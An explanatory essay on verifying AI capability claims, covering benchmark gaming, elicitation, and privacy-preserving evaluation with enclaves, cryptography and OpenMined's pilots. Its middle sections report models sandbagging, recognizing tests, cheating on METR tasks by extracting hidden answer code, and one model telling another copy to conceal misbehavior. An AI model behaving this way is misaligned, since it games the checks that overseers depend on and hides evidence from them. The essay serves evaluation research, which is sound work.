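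The same test also contained errors that pushed scores down. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an older model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In many cases, the automatic check rejected correct solutions, for instance because it required a function name that was not in the task description. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this test and calls for more tests written in private.

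### Scores that never appear

A developer can also get a misleadingly high score by running a test many times and publishing only the best result. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, which the site uses to rate the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google tested ten.

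To see what a company could gain this way, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model then received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of the second gap may also be luck, since the margins of error overlap. The experiment covered only two pairs of models, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize. Still, picking the best of several scores exaggerates ability here, just as it does when a lab picks among its checkpoints. Private testing makes the exaggeration harder to correct because readers don't know how many variants a company tried.

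A developer hiding a strong model could use the same privilege to test its variants privately and withdraw the *highest* score. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, perhaps to three.

There is some evidence that developers don't often exaggerate their models' scores. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own result. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. However, the check covers only one test and one model per developer, and its margin of error is wide enough that it could miss an exaggeration of several points. It also can't detect contamination, because Epoch asked the same questions as the developers, so memorized answers would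 have raised both scores.

Keeping a test secret prevents a model from memorizing the exact questions. But the model's owner may see the questions during an ordinary black-box test, so the evaluator needs either new questions for the next run or a double-blind arrangement like OpenMined's.

Keeping a test's questions secret does not prevent selective reporting. On Chatbot Arena, companies could still pick their best score even though users kept writing new prompts. The evaluator can remedy this by keeping a record of every run. Secrecy also does not stop a developer from training on questions similar to those in the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. To rule this out, an evaluator has to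 keep the test's style and subject secret as well, or use several very different tests.

### When the setup holds a model back

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If the evaluator does it poorly, the score will be too low even when nobody intends to deceive.

A small difference in settings can make a model score well below its best, as OpenAI's complaint about the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 shows. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. When OpenAI changed the two settings that control how much the model remembers, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI prefers the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible because Sol's training and commercial products both use the settings that the Standard harness left out. OpenAI says other outside testers had made the same mistake before.

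Test results depend on the model's tools too. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built its own map readers, search programs and planners for individual games. A test without a code environment would not have shown that it could do this.

Evaluators also need time and computing budget. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a suitable harness or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. A limit on how many prompts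 an evaluator may send can also leave too little data to distinguish between two models' capabilities.

Further training can also improve a model's best performance. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies should train special versions for a dangerous task just to find out how good the model could become at it. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through. Anyone ranking models has to decide whether an ability that takes a week of extra training belongs to the model the lab has now. If the lab could easily do that training, an outsider worried about danger should probably count the ability.

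### Refusals and the version without safeguards

Safeguards can lower a model's score without reducing its ability. If a model refuses to answer a question about viruses, the test records a failure, even if the model could have answered correctly.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, tried to separate knowledge from refusal in four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger the safety filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each got 70 to 75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other models with fewer than 15%. An evaluator who saw only the second set of results would have ranked o1 far behind GPT-4o, although the two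 knew about the same amount of chemistry.

For this reason, evaluators ask for a version without safeguards, such as the "helpful-only" models that companies already keep internally. The evaluators want to know what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights, and what the company's own staff can do today. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results both with and without safeguards, because the results with safeguards show whether the protections work. Charnock and colleagues warn that some developers report only the results with safeguards, which can make a system look less dangerous than it is.

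To remove safeguards, the owner can switch off a separate filter that blocks certain prompts or answers, but a trained tendency to refuse is part of the weights. The helpful-only version therefore has somewhat different weights from the version on sale, and its abilities may differ a little too. The evaluator also has to trust that the owner made it with care. An owner that wanted a rival model to look weak could supply a helpful-only version of it that is worse at everything.

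### Models that recognize a test

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer can make a model sandbag, or the model can do it without instructions, for example because it learned in training that a high score on a dangerous task leads to restrictions. The second kind requires the model to recognize that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Recent models often seem to recognize tests. METR (2026) observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research was similarly concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might have come from recognizing the test rather than from honesty. These observations weaken the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in real work, though neither shows that a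 model hid an ability.

Reading a model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, is a partial check that can help an evaluator tell a refusal or a half-hearted attempt from a real limit. OpenAI gave METR this text for Sol, and METR praises the company for not training against it, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR finds the visible misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model with much less visible misbehavior might worry METR more, because it could have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that conventional pre-release tests can't rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

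### One model, three results

Sol cheated to score higher in METR's main test. The test gives a model over 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and about a day. From the results, METR estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

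Sol's result depends on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, but it would have been far ahead of both under the most generous rule.

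Each rule has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a bug, which is not the skill the test is meant to measure. Leaving out these attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, though it would be a sensible compromise if the attempts were spread evenly across tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and on the general trend in AI, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

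The rule for scoring cheating can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 30 and fails 20, while model B solves 60 and fails 40 without cheating. If cheating counts as failure, B wins by 60% to 50%. If it counts as success, A wins by 80% to 60%. If the evaluator leaves out the tasks on which A cheated, A wins by 71% (50 of 70) to 60%. The evaluator should fix the rule before seeing any results, or an owner could argue for whichever rule suits it. Clearer instructions may also reduce cheating, since METR believes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

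### What deeper access adds

How well an evaluator can find a model's limits depends on how much access the owner gives the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues sort this access into three levels, which the table summarizes.

| Access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers. The owner may add raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version and the option to switch off safety filters |
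| Grey-box | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data, change how it chooses words, and see the probabilities it gives to possible words and some internal signals |
| White-box | Read and change all the model's internal activity, and train it toward any goal the evaluator specifies |

Black-box access with all the extras removes many of the errors described so far. But the result still depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting, and evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

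At the grey-box level, seeing the model's probabilities makes measurements more precise. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer 30% of the time. An evaluator who samples 100 answers gets an estimate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, while one who sees the probabilities can read off the 30% directly. Further training is more important for finding hidden ability. If training on a few examples raises a very low score to a high one, the model probably had the ability already and was refusing, misunderstanding the task or sandbagging. If it takes many examples, it is hard to tell whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

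White-box access lets an evaluator check a model's internals for signs that it is holding back, instead of inferring this from its answers. Researchers have had some success doing this on models with public weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model as of January 2026. It is unclear how well it would work on the much larger models that matter most here.

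Each level also exposes more of the owner's secrets. Even word probabilities can let an outsider work out parts of a model's architecture, and full access to its internal activity could help someone reconstruct some of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an intermediate arrangement called "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. This would give most of the benefits of white-box access if the owner could be confident that the results didn't leak the weights indirectly.

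An evaluator comparing a lab's models needs, at minimum, equal access to all of them. If the lab offers a month of grey-box access to the model it calls its best and a few days of black-box access to the rest, the named model will probably score highest for that reason alone.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A high score on questions that a model can't have seen is good evidence of ability, provided the evaluator has checked for cheating and asked enough questions to make luck unlikely. A low score is much weaker evidence of inability, because the model may have had a poor harness, too little compute or a reason to refuse or hold back. Better elicitation can rule out some of these explanations, but an evaluator can rarely be sure that no better method exists.

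The claim that a named model is the strongest on a list depends on the other models scoring lower. A single high score from one of them could refute the claim, but their low scores support it only to the extent that someone tried hard to raise them. The evaluator should therefore spend most of its effort on the models that the owner says are weaker. It could also ask for the owner's best internal result on each of these models and the harness that produced it, and investigate any model that scores much worse in the evaluator's own tests.

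## How secure computation compares models without revealing them

Testing a lab's models thoroughly takes deep access, which risks exposing both the owner's weights and the evaluator's questions. Cryptographers have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades. Two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer, but neither wants to reveal anything else about their wealth. They could each tell a friend they both trust how much they have, and the friend would announce only who is richer. Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) showed that they can get the same answer without the friend.

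Suppose Alice has 6 million and Bob has 4 million, and both know that each fortune is a whole number of millions from 1 to 10. Yao's method then works like this:

1. Bob picks a large random number and encrypts it with Alice's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but only Alice can undo. He subtracts 3, which is one less than his millions, and sends Alice the result.
2. Alice doesn't know how much Bob subtracted, so she decrypts ten consecutive numbers, beginning with the one she received. The fourth turns back into Bob's random number and the others into meaningless numbers, but she can't tell which is which.
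3. She replaces each of the ten with its remainder after division by a large prime, which keeps Bob from working backwards. She leaves the first six remainders alone because she has 6 million, adds 1 to the other four, and sends Bob the prime and the list.
4. Bob compares the fourth remainder with that of his own random number. They match, so Alice has at least 4 million, and he tells her so.

If Alice had only 3 million, the fourth remainder would be off by one. Bob can't tell whether she changed any of the other nine, because he never knew their original values.

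Yao also stated a theorem that for any yes-or-no question about two private inputs, some protocol reveals the answer and practically nothing else. The amount of communication grows roughly in proportion to the size of the computation. Running a language model is a very large computation, but the theorem still applies, so two parties could in principle compare models this way.

### What each side has to hide

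In the version for models, the owner enters the weights, the evaluator enters a secret test, and the computation outputs only the name of the top scorer. Other outputs are possible. In *A Multi-dimensional Yao's Millionaire Protocol*, Atallah and Du consider two people who each hold a list of numbers and want to know only whether every number on one list is larger than its counterpart on the other. This would suit an evaluator who doesn't want to combine several tests into one score. If the first model loses one or more tests, nobody learns which ones.

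*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) formally defines the underlying conflict. A mutual privacy problem exists when the owner and the evaluator each require some of what the other wants to keep private. Evaluators would like access to weights, training details and versions without safeguards. The owner does not need to read the evaluator's questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds. The usual way to get this is to watch the evaluator work, which exposes the questions.

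Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen scandal to show why evaluators need privacy. Volkswagen's cars had software that recognized an official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would find it easier to cheat, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

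One objection to keeping the evaluator's methods secret is that an owner who can see them can help improve them. Anthropic made this point after an early audit by the group now called METR. It matters for ranking models because the owner often knows best how to get a high score from its own model, but the owner can hand over its best harness and settings without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues also consider the objection that secret evaluations escape public scrutiny, and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators.

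They mention a neutral intermediary as one solution, who would play the same role as the millionaires' friend. But it is hard to find an organization to which a lab would give that much control. Four techniques can use mathematics or hardware to do at least part of the intermediary's job.

| Technique | Hides the questions from the owner | Hides the weights from the evaluator | Shows that the agreed computation ran |
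|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | Only in slower versions |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes, if the owner runs the model | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hardware is sound |

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without learning anything about each other's inputs "beyond what is revealed by the output itself" (*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, 2025). Many systems do this by splitting every number into shares. To share the number 7 between two servers, a system might give one server 52 and the other −45. To share the number 5, it might give them −20 and 25. Each server can add its own two shares without talking to the other. The first gets 32 and the second gets −20, which add up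 to 12, the sum of 7 and 5. Real systems choose the shares at random and let the arithmetic wrap around at a fixed large number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the original number.

Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange messages. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. It also uses functions that are neither sums nor products, which the servers have to approximate or compute with special protocols.

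As a result, this technique is extremely slow for language models. PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, takes about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies. At that speed, testing one model on 500 questions with 200-token answers would take about 347 days, and a model of that size is small by current standards. More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. Newer systems are faster, but most researchers still test them on much smaller models. *FuseFSS* (2026), for example, needed about a quarter less time than the best earlier system of its kind on BERT-large, a text-analysis model from 2018.

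PUMA splits the work among three servers and assumes that they all follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages. Servers that pool their shares can rebuild the secrets. In a two-party system where the owner and the evaluator each run one server, neither has a reason to give its shares away, but each must either trust the other to follow the protocol or use a slower one that detects cheating.

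### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, a computer can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The evaluator encrypts its questions, and the owner's server runs the model on the encrypted questions, so the weights never leave the owner's machines. The answers are also encrypted, and only the evaluator can decrypt them.

The server can't compute functions such as square roots directly, so engineers replace them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further computation, so the server must periodically restore that capacity through a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping.

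In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) put the slowdown at up to 10,000 times and described the method as impractical for language models. The method has improved a lot since. A year later, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model with 8 billion parameters took 366 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens on one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centers. In November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 for the same model and prompt length, and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover one pass through the model, which produces a single token of the answer. Long answers still take a great deal of computation, and frontier models are far larger.

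For comparing models, the lack of any check on the computation is a bigger problem than speed. Fan and colleagues assume that the server runs the agreed program. An evaluator who decrypts an answer can't tell which weights produced it, so the owner could run a weak model and present it as a strong one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a model's owner show that the right weights produced an answer. The owner first publishes a commitment, a value that binds the owner to those weights without revealing them. After running the model, the owner sends the evaluator the answer and a proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights, but the owner still sees the question.

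Freivalds' algorithm, a much older method, shows that checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose a server claims that the product of two large matrices X and W is Y. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares Yr with X(Wr), which takes far fewer steps than multiplying X and W again. If Y is wrong, each random vector reveals the error at least half the time, so the chance that twenty vectors all fail to reveal it is less than one in a million. Modern proof systems also use random checks, and add steps that keep the proof from leaking the weights.

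The model's owner does most of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that producing a proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter and token, which is 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM on a model with 13 billion parameters. FlashProve, which also hides the weights, takes 0.56 picoseconds on a much larger model, counting only the parameters that the model uses for each token. If that rate held for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, a proof covering 1,000 tokens would take 56 seconds. The *Sable* system reaches similar speeds, but its proofs aren't yet zero-knowledge.

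Part of the improvement comes from newer chips, and the time a proof takes still varies greatly with the software and hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, took 526 seconds for 16 tokens on ordinary processors.

The evaluator needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. But the owner sees the questions, and Bucknall and colleagues found that two earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits assumed the owner could see the whole audit. The technique therefore works best with questions the evaluator is willing to use only once.

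### Secure enclaves

An enclave is much faster because it runs the ordinary computation on unencrypted numbers, inside hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from looking inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how two parties who don't trust the operator or each other can come to rely on an enclave.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops. An operator who copies the memory or the disk should find only encrypted data.

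Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the data out, so the parties also need to know what is running there. In a process called measurement, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control as the machine starts, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. The hardware then signs an attestation report containing these hashes and a public key that the enclave generated when it started. Only this enclave, running this software, can read data encrypted with that key.

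A hash alone shows only that some fixed software is running. It can link that software to its source code if developers publish the code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles it gets a bit-for-bit identical file and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can compile the code or rely on someone it trusts to do so. One honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

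Each party checks that the signature on the report traces back to the manufacturer. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied, so that the operator can't present an old report. It then compares every hash with the expected value. The owner uploads its weights and the evaluator uploads its questions only if every check passes. Both sides may also have code they want to keep secret, which complicates the review. OpenMined's PySyft manages the approval of such code.

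The slowdown is small. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4 to 8% loss in throughput on H100s, and Zhou and colleagues cite an overhead below 7% for most queries. The overhead can be higher when data has to move between chips. Chrapek and colleagues found overheads of 12 to 24% when the model ran across two ordinary processors using one enclave design. Frontier models need many chips, so figures for a single chip may understate the slowdown.

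The main assumption is that the operator and the chip manufacturer don't collude, because together they could forge an attestation. Users also have to trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers of software, whose source code is secret. The assumption of no collusion is harder to accept when the model's owner also operates the cloud, as Google does. According to *Verifiable, private AI*, a Google Cloud announcement (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), customers of Google's Confidential Space service can now have Intel check the attestation instead, which removes one reason to rely on Google.

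Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard practice to leave these attacks out of the security analysis, along with side channels, which are indirect leaks such as differences in timing. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can extract secrets from several current enclave designs. The server should therefore be in a building that neither the owner nor the evaluator controls.

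Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers enclaves and related hardware good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. For the most sensitive cases, he proposes a highly secure data center that both sides oversee. A lab's strongest unreleased model may well be one of these cases, since foreign governments have good reasons to want it.

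### Eight models and one label

Of these techniques, only enclaves could plausibly run a full capability test on large models today while keeping both sides' secrets. Suppose a lab declares eight models and both parties want to learn only which one scores highest.

1. The parties agree on a program that specifies the harness, the budget per question, the scoring rule and how to break ties.
2. The owner gives the models random labels from A to H and publishes a commitment to each set of weights. The evaluator publishes a commitment to its test.
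3. One party starts an enclave with the program, and both check the attestation.
4. The owner uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the test. The program stops if anything doesn't match the commitments.
5. The program runs every model on every question, adds up the scores and outputs the label of the winner.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

The output is one of eight labels, so it carries at most 3 bits of information (2³ = 8). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The label carries less if people could already guess the winner. If everyone gave model A a 90% chance and the other seven equal shares of the rest, the label would carry about 0.75 bits on average.

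These figures hold only if the label is the only information that gets out. The running time also leaks information if the program runs longer when a model reasons longer, as does an error message that identifies which model crashed. The program should therefore take a fixed amount of time and report every failure in the same way.

Revealing so little also makes the result less useful. With eight closely matched models, the winner may have won by luck, and the label doesn't show how close the others came. It would be better for the program to check the narrower claim that no listed model beats the named one by more than an agreed margin, and to report only yes or no, which takes a single bit.

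Neither output shows whether the test brought out each model's best performance. Nobody can tell from a label whether model F refused half the questions or its harness was broken. The program could count refusals and failed runs and withhold a result if there were too many, but this would catch only problems that somebody foresaw. An evaluator who can read the answers will learn far more than 3 bits about the models, but the owner should probably accept that for most purposes, as owners already do in ordinary black-box tests.

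### How repeated questions leak more

Small leaks add up when a party can ask multiple questions. Suppose model C scored 73% and the evaluator may ask only whether its score is at least some number. It asks about 50 (yes), 75 (no), 62 (yes), 68 (yes), 71 (yes), 73 (yes) and 74 (no), which leaves only 73. Seven questions are always enough, because there are 101 whole-number scores from 0 to 100 and seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 cases. With 56 questions, the evaluator could recover the scores of all eight models. It could also get the complete ranking by running the protocol seven times and removing the winner each time.

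The owner can also exploit repetition by submitting fake models. If it submitted one that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question and learned the score, it would know how many of the correct answers are B. It could learn more from the scores of other fake models.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of questions and their wording in advance. Ten yes-or-no answers reveal at most ten bits, whatever the questions are. An enclave that deletes everything has no record of how many questions it has answered, but each party can keep its own count if every run requires its approval. A strict limit reduces accuracy, since the evaluator may be unable to retest the winner on fresh questions or investigate a strange result.

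Differential privacy is a way to limit leakage by adding random noise to the result. Zhou and colleagues give the standard definition. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here a record is one test question. If ε is small, replacing a question hardly changes the probability of any result, so the result reveals little about that question. The term δ allows for rare exceptions and can be zero.

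Replacing one question in a test of n questions changes the score by at most 1/n. A common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a standard deviation of √2/(nε). For 200 questions and ε = 1, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the test's existing standard error of about 3.5 points. With ε = 0.1, it grows to 7.1 points, more than enough to hide a lead of 4 points.

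Repeated use requires more noise in each score because the values of ε add up. If the parties allow a total ε of 1 and want a separate score for each of eight models, each score gets an ε of 1/8 and noise of about 5.7 points. Differential privacy adds much less noise to scores on larger tests. With ten times as many questions, the noise would be about 0.57 points.

The noise should be added to the final score, not to the prompts. Huang and colleagues point out that methods that add noise to prompts can make a model perform worse. In a capability test, that would distort the measurement.

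This form of differential privacy protects the evaluator's questions better than it protects the owner. It hides the effect of any single question, but a model's overall ability affects its answers to all of them. Adding enough noise to hide that ability would make the score useless. An owner that wants to keep its scores secret has to limit the questions instead.

### Correct results from the wrong inputs

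These techniques solve different parts of the problem, and a real evaluation usually needs several of them. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, proposed a framework for combining them. Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that people can use it for an agreed purpose and for nothing else. The framework has five parts:

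| Part | What it provides | What supplies it in a model comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can compute on data without seeing it | Multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, enclaves |
| Output privacy | The result doesn't give away too much about the data | Query limits, differential privacy |
| Input verification | The data is genuine and comes from the right source | Commitments and signatures, but only in part |
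| Output verification | The agreed computation produced the result | Zero-knowledge proofs, attestation |
| Flow governance | The agreed people decide what runs and who sees the result | Approval by both parties |

The protocol's weak point is that it can't verify its inputs. If a millionaire enters a false balance, the protocol will correctly compare the wrong numbers. Yao showed how to catch someone who breaks the protocol's rules, but he recognized from the start that no protocol can stop someone from following every rule while lying about their balance.

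In the comparison of eight models, the owner could enter a damaged copy of its strongest model under the label G. It could enter the same weak weights several times, or leave out a ninth model that would have won. The attestation would still be valid, every hash would match, and the program would correctly name the best of the models it received. The evaluator could also enter a bad test, such as one with wrong answers in the key, and the owner could not tell.

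Publishing commitments helps only a little, because the owner may have committed to the wrong weights. Outsiders also can't impose these techniques. Zhou and colleagues reviewed ten cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider and found that all of them need the provider's cooperation. They add that researchers have hardly studied providers that misreport which model they are running.

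A millionaire could back up the claimed balance with a statement signed by a bank. The equivalent for a lab would be independent evidence of which weights it entered. Proofs tied to a particular model's identity can supply some of that evidence.

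## What OpenMined's tools do and what the pilots showed

OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017, builds software that lets people study data and models they can't see. Its main product, PySyft, is a free, open-source Python library. Much of its work is helping two organizations agree on exactly which program will run on their secrets, running that program, and releasing only the result they agreed on. It can also use secure enclaves and other methods of secure computation. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had used PySyft to test one of Google's commercial models without seeing the weights or showing Google their prompts.

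### From a question to an answer

*Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study published on the British government's website, describes the drawbacks of the three ways auditors have traditionally studied a company's system. Running a copy of the system may take a great deal of computing power, and the copy can come to differ from the version customers use. Visiting the company's offices limits who can take part and when. With an interface the company builds for them, auditors can ask only the kinds of question the company chose to support.

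With PySyft, the company loads the real data or model onto a server that it controls, which OpenMined calls a Datasite. It also publishes a mock version that has the same structure but invented contents. For a table of user records, the mock would have the same columns filled with imaginary people. The outsider writes a program, debugs it on the mock and submits it. The company's staff read the code and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse. If they approve it, the server runs the program on the real data or model and sends back the answer. The outsider can ask almost any question that can be written as a program, and never handles the original.

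The company's right to refuse is an obvious weakness. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Beers and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that owners could veto any question in every deployment up to then. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research. They are otherwise enthusiastic about the technology, though not entirely disinterested. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, their center and Google were early supporters of PySyft.

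### Trials with logs, training data and a toy model

OpenMined first deployed this workflow at technology companies to study recommendation algorithms. After a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, governments and online platforms formed the Christchurch Call to act against extremist content. In a project that ended in November 2023, OpenMined installed PySyft at the video site Dailymotion and at LinkedIn, and four outside researchers queried the platforms' logs of user interactions. PySyft protected individual users with differential privacy, within a limit each company set.

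Beers and Toner report that researchers in the Dailymotion study found the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. That finding is only as reliable as the data, which Dailymotion uploaded itself. Beers and Toner mention that future versions of the software could include checks against an owner deleting logs or swapping the model under audit for a different one.

OpenMined then worked with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, on a language model's training data. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, and an evaluator searched them for three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous pathogens. EleutherAI knew which documents were relevant, so it could measure how well the search worked. For a common soil bacterium, the search found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of what it returned was relevant. For influenza, it found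 57%, and only 21% of what it returned was relevant.

The evaluator could not read the documents the search had missed. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should first measure a method's accuracy on their own data, because they will struggle to measure it on data they can't see. An evaluator who tests a hidden model and receives only a score has much the same difficulty. EleutherAI also left open how an evaluator could confirm that the program had run as agreed and on the data the owner had promised.

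A 2024 trial addressed part of that problem with an enclave, whose attestation shows which program ran. OpenMined set it up with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, instead of a confidential test. Each ran its own Datasite and sent its model or data to the enclave, which used an Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud.

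With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The team cared more about the other 96%, because asking a tiny model five questions shows little about how much computing is needed but a fair amount about how much time people need. The participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the institute could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a lab would be unlikely to accept for its own model.

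### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had something to lose. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say they aimed to prevent models from gaining an unfair advantage by seeing the test questions beforehand. They did not set out to rank Google's models. The pilot addresses a gap that Bucknall and colleagues had identified a year earlier, when they concluded that existing arrangements for outside testing protected evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

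Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap Gemini model, and two organizations evaluated it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

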